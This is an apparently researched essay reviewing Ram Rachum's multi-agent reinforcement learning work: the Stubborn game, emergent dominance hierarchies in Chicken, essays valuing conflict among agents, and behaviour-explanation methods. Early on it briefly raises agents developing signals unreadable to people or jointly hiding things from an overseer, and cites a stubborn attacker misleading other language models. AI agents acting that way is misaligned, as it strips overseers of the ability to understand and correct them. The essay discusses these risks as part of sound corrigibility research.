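In *Ram Rachum*, a Future of Life Institute profile in his own words, Rachum says he hopes to solve two problems, interpretability (whether people can understand why an AI system acts as it does) and corrigibility (whether they can correct it). He believes that a group of agents working together can help with both, because a team of people works more transparently than one person.

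The profile gives no mechanism, but a plausible one is that teams are easier to observe and correct than individuals. One person can reach a decision without anyone else learning why, but a team has to divide the work, make requests and settle objections, and an outsider can follow much of that. A manager can also overrule or replace one member without rebuilding the team. If artificial agents had to work like this, part of their reasoning would pass between them, where people could inspect it.

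Stubborn is a very small example of the same idea. When its agents disagree, an observer can see the dispute and count how many turns it lasts, whereas a single network given all four estimates would simply choose left or right. But the experiment did not establish that an observer can learn anything about the rewards from a long dispute.

Groups can also go wrong together, even when their discussion is visible. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, a single stubborn attacker led many of the other language models to a wrong answer. Someone reading the whole transcript could still trace the error to its source. So a group may be easier to correct than a single agent, if somebody reads the exchanges and can tell a good reason from mere persistence. Correcting the group becomes much harder if the agents develop signals that people can't read, or if they all benefit from hiding something from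 the overseer. Rachum doesn't discuss these possibilities in the profile.

### Before Stubborn

Two projects from 2022 led up to the game. One is Rachum's paper *Fruit Slots*, whose subtitle describes an experiment with implicit communication, meaning communication without a dedicated channel. Stubborn continues this interest, since an agent can communicate with its partner only through the reward it keeps choosing. The other is a poster on using sequential social dilemmas to produce aligned AI. Rachum presented it that October at AISIC, an AI safety conference in Haifa, where it won the Outstanding Poster award. The visitors included Stuart Russell, whose coffee robot later led Rachum indirectly to Stubborn.

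In the same month he was running a chase game in which predators earned points for staying close to any of several prey. One predator ran past two prey to reach a third, although any of them would have earned it the same reward. It had learned to hunt that one, and changing its habit risked a lower reward in the short term. Rachum considered this "the very phenomenon that I'm studying", because people also follow poor habits and yet manage to form a functioning society. Many researchers would instead have tried to correct the habit by making the agent explore more. His interest in such habits led to his game of musical chairs, in which agents settled into fixed seats, and to the experiments that eventually displaced Stubborn.

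### Hawks and doves

Those experiments use the game of Chicken, in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". A player does best by playing hawk against a dove, less well when both play dove, worse by playing dove against a hawk, and worst when both play hawk.

In early 2023, Rachum let two identical learners with separate networks play Chicken repeatedly. One learned always to play hawk and the other always to play dove. Once one played hawk slightly more often, the other earned more by playing dove more often, which made hawk even more profitable for the first. The pair avoided the heavy losses that come when both play hawk, but the dove earned less than the hawk in every round and would have earned even less by switching to hawk.

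He then numbered six agents from 0 to 5 and paired them at random for 20 rounds at a time. Each agent saw its opponent's number. The agents usually settled on one of two rules: the agent with the higher number plays hawk, or the agent with the lower number does. How much each agent earned therefore depended on an otherwise meaningless number.

By April, Rachum had cut each meeting to a single round and was looking at the ranking more closely. The ranking was transitive, so if X played hawk to Y, and Y to Z, then X played hawk to Z. The agents followed it without seeing their own numbers or the games of other pairs. When he raised the learning rate, so that each update changed the policies more, the ranking became unstable. Agent 5 began on top, agent 4 replaced it, and agent 1 later took over for the rest of the run.

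Several researchers correctly guessed why an agent's rank tended to follow its number. Each agent received its opponent's number as a single quantity, which made a rule such as "play dove to high numbers" easy to learn. Rachum then gave every opponent its own on-off input, so the numbers had no natural order. In that run the agents took longer to form a ranking, their numbers no longer predicted their places, and the ranking was no longer transitive. Agent 2 played hawk to agent 5, agent 5 played hawk to agent 4, and agent 4 played hawk to agent 2.

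In the newsletter that reported this run, Rachum called Chicken the most interesting direction he was exploring and admitted that he was no longer very excited about Stubborn.

### Dominance hierarchies

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed the six-agent game into a full study. They trained 300 separate populations with PPO, the algorithm they had used for Stubborn. In each episode every agent played one round against a random opponent and observed only who that opponent was. An agent's reward depended on both choices:

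| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk over 55 percentage points more often in their meetings. Rachum and colleagues report in the short version, published at AAMAS 2024, that all 300 populations settled into a hierarchy. The populations formed 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle.

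Chance would not produce so few cycles. If a coin toss decided which agent dominated in each of the 15 pairs, only about 2% of hierarchies would have no cycles. But each agent's place in the hierarchy looks random. There are 720 ways to rank six agents without a cycle, and 300 random draws from them would give about 245 different rankings.

Nearly all the rankings in the paper were transitive, even though they, like the results of the April 2023 run, had no visible connection with the agents' numbers. The cycle Rachum saw in that run may therefore have arisen by chance rather than from how he encoded the numbers, although the two experiments may have differed in other settings.

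The researchers tested whether a hierarchy depends on agents recognising each other by replacing the opponent's identity with a random number in a share of episodes that ranged from none to all. The more often agents saw the true identity, the more firmly pairs settled into one hawk and one dove.

A hierarchy could also outlast most of its members. The researchers moved a few trained agents into a group of untrained ones and checked whether the newcomers ended up in the same relationships with each other as the agents they had replaced. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of these relationships matched, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rachum and colleagues point out that trained agents punish any subordinate that plays hawk against them, since both then lose 10 points. That doesn't fully explain how two newcomers learn which of them ranks higher. Perhaps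 newcomers become bolder with everyone when the trained agents yield to them, and more timid when the trained agents punish them.

The paper's comparison with animals is less convincing. The researchers compared their agents by eye with captive hens and mice, and for the mice they chose the learning rate that maximized the similarity. In both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle, but this is partly arithmetic, since a three-way tie in a ranking of 12 can include a middle rank in three positions and the top rank in only one.

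Rachum wrote in 2023 that he had not yet connected the Chicken experiments well enough to his long-term goals. The paper connects them through a hypothesis that if advanced agents balanced rivalry within the group against the demands of a task, as people do, human operators might recognise the process and find it easier to understand and correct. The experiments don't test this, and the hierarchies give some reason to doubt it. An operator who sees agent 3 give way to agent 5 learns which one ranks higher, but the ranks are arbitrary, so they don't show which agent is right.

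### Who yields, and who pays for it

Both projects are about which of two agents gives way, and each agent faces a similar calculation. With the rewards in the table, an agent should play hawk if its opponent is more than 62% likely to play dove. The threshold in the worked example from Stubborn was similar, at about two thirds.

Yielding has very different consequences in Chicken and Stubborn. In a Chicken hierarchy without cycles, the top agent earns 5 points per round, each rank below earns 1.4 less, and the bottom agent earns −2. In Stubborn, a convention that one agent always yields benefits both equally. A stable yielder emerged in Chicken, but Rachum and his co-authors report none in Stubborn, though their averaged measurement could have hidden one. One might expect a stable yielder to emerge more easily in Stubborn, because neither agent has a reason to resist the arrangement.

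One possible reason is that the feedback that drove the Chicken players into opposite roles is much weaker under Stubborn's rules. In Chicken, two doves are an unstable pair because either can gain 5 points by switching to hawk. In Stubborn, two agents that yield at the same time still end their skirmish with a reward, and an agent that insisted instead would gain only half of its expected advantage. That is less than 1 point for an agent that estimates its choice to be 5 points better and knows that its partner disagrees. Opposite roles are also harder to learn in Stubborn, because a player has to respond to two imprecise estimates and the record of the dispute, while a Chicken player needs only one habit for each opponent.

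### Conflict as something to keep

In 2025, Rachum and David Manheim began *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, in which they treat disagreement between agents as useful. In Stubborn, fighting is worthwhile only if it improves the agents' choices, but in the essays Manheim and Rachum value conflict more broadly. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought which holds that democracies work because of conflict and power play between parties rather than calm debate.

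The last of the three essays, *12 Angry Agents, or: A Plan for AI Empathy*, applies this to the film *12 Angry Men*. A jury votes 11 to 1 to convict a boy of murdering his father, and the lone dissenter gradually persuades the others. The evidence includes the boy's shouted threat to kill his father. During the argument, a juror who wants a conviction shouts the same threat at the dissenter, which shows that people can say it without meaning it. Manheim and Rachum conclude that a group judges better when its own conflicts resemble the one it is judging, and propose that designers make AI agents come into conflict as the jurors do.

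They also sketch how to give agents something like pain. When an agent's reward fell below a threshold, the program would add random noise to the agent's network, making it perform worse. A partner that depended on the agent would then learn to avoid hurting it. They acknowledge that a competitor might instead learn to hurt it on purpose. They call the model "a wild, wild guess" and leave open how agents would get from pain to empathy, or from empathy to real tasks.

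This is the closest Rachum comes to answering the objection that groups can go wrong together. If agents have real conflicts, somebody is more likely to challenge a bad consensus. But a dissenter can also lead a group into a mistake. The attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments does this the same way the dissenting juror corrects one, by holding out against a majority and winning people over. Manheim and Rachum note that some of the jurors gave in to peer pressure rather than argument, so the film doesn't show that conflict favours whoever is right.

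### From social behaviour to explanation

Rachum also aimed for emergent reciprocity, in which agents learn without instruction to return good treatment. His profile mentions LOLA and M-FOS, algorithms that let an agent account for how its partners are learning. In June 2025, Rachum was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he was investigating why cooperation among his agents rose and fell.

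When the agents in one of Rachum's experiments did not reciprocate, he wanted to know whether the environment gave them no reason to or something else was wrong. To find out, he developed a technique he later named Experience Breakdown. A researcher expresses a behaviour as a number, and the technique searches the agent's training for the moments that most encouraged that behaviour. By October 2025, Rachum was describing this work as a pivot away from the social behaviour of agents.

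He found that existing methods could explain a single action or a whole policy, but not a pattern such as a robot's limp, where each movement may look reasonable by itself. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour measure as any function that turns a policy into a number, with a higher number meaning more of the behaviour. Most of its examples use an agent's action probabilities in a fixed set of situations. For instance, reciprocity in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is measured as the average probability that an agent copies its opponent's last move.

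Stubborn's insistence probability fits this definition. *BXRL* also covers differences between two situations. Subtracting an agent's insistence probability after four turns of disagreement from its probability after one would directly measure how much the agent softens. But *BXRL* warns that a policy may behave arbitrarily in situations it never encounters. This is a problem for Stubborn too, because its agents may have had little practice with long disputes.

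In March 2026, Rachum reported that Experience Breakdown had explained almost nothing in a driving simulation. Features of the training algorithm moved the network in a different direction from the one the technique assumed, so its results sometimes indicated that training was discouraging a behaviour that was in fact increasing. It also often selected moments that seemed to have little to do with the behaviour. *BXRL* therefore defines the problem and describes how researchers might adapt three existing methods to it, without implementing any of them.

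In April, after submitting the paper to the Reinforcement Learning Conference, Rachum had "mixed feelings" about it because it offered no solution. He was considering whether to repair Experience Breakdown or develop a way to compare explanation methods. He was also preparing for another summer at the Berkeley centre. He wrote that the technique had worked in his multi-agent experiments the previous summer, and he suspected this was because those agents had less to observe. The agents in Stubborn also observe very little, so the game might suit a repaired version of the technique, which could be used to look for the moments in training that taught them to yield.
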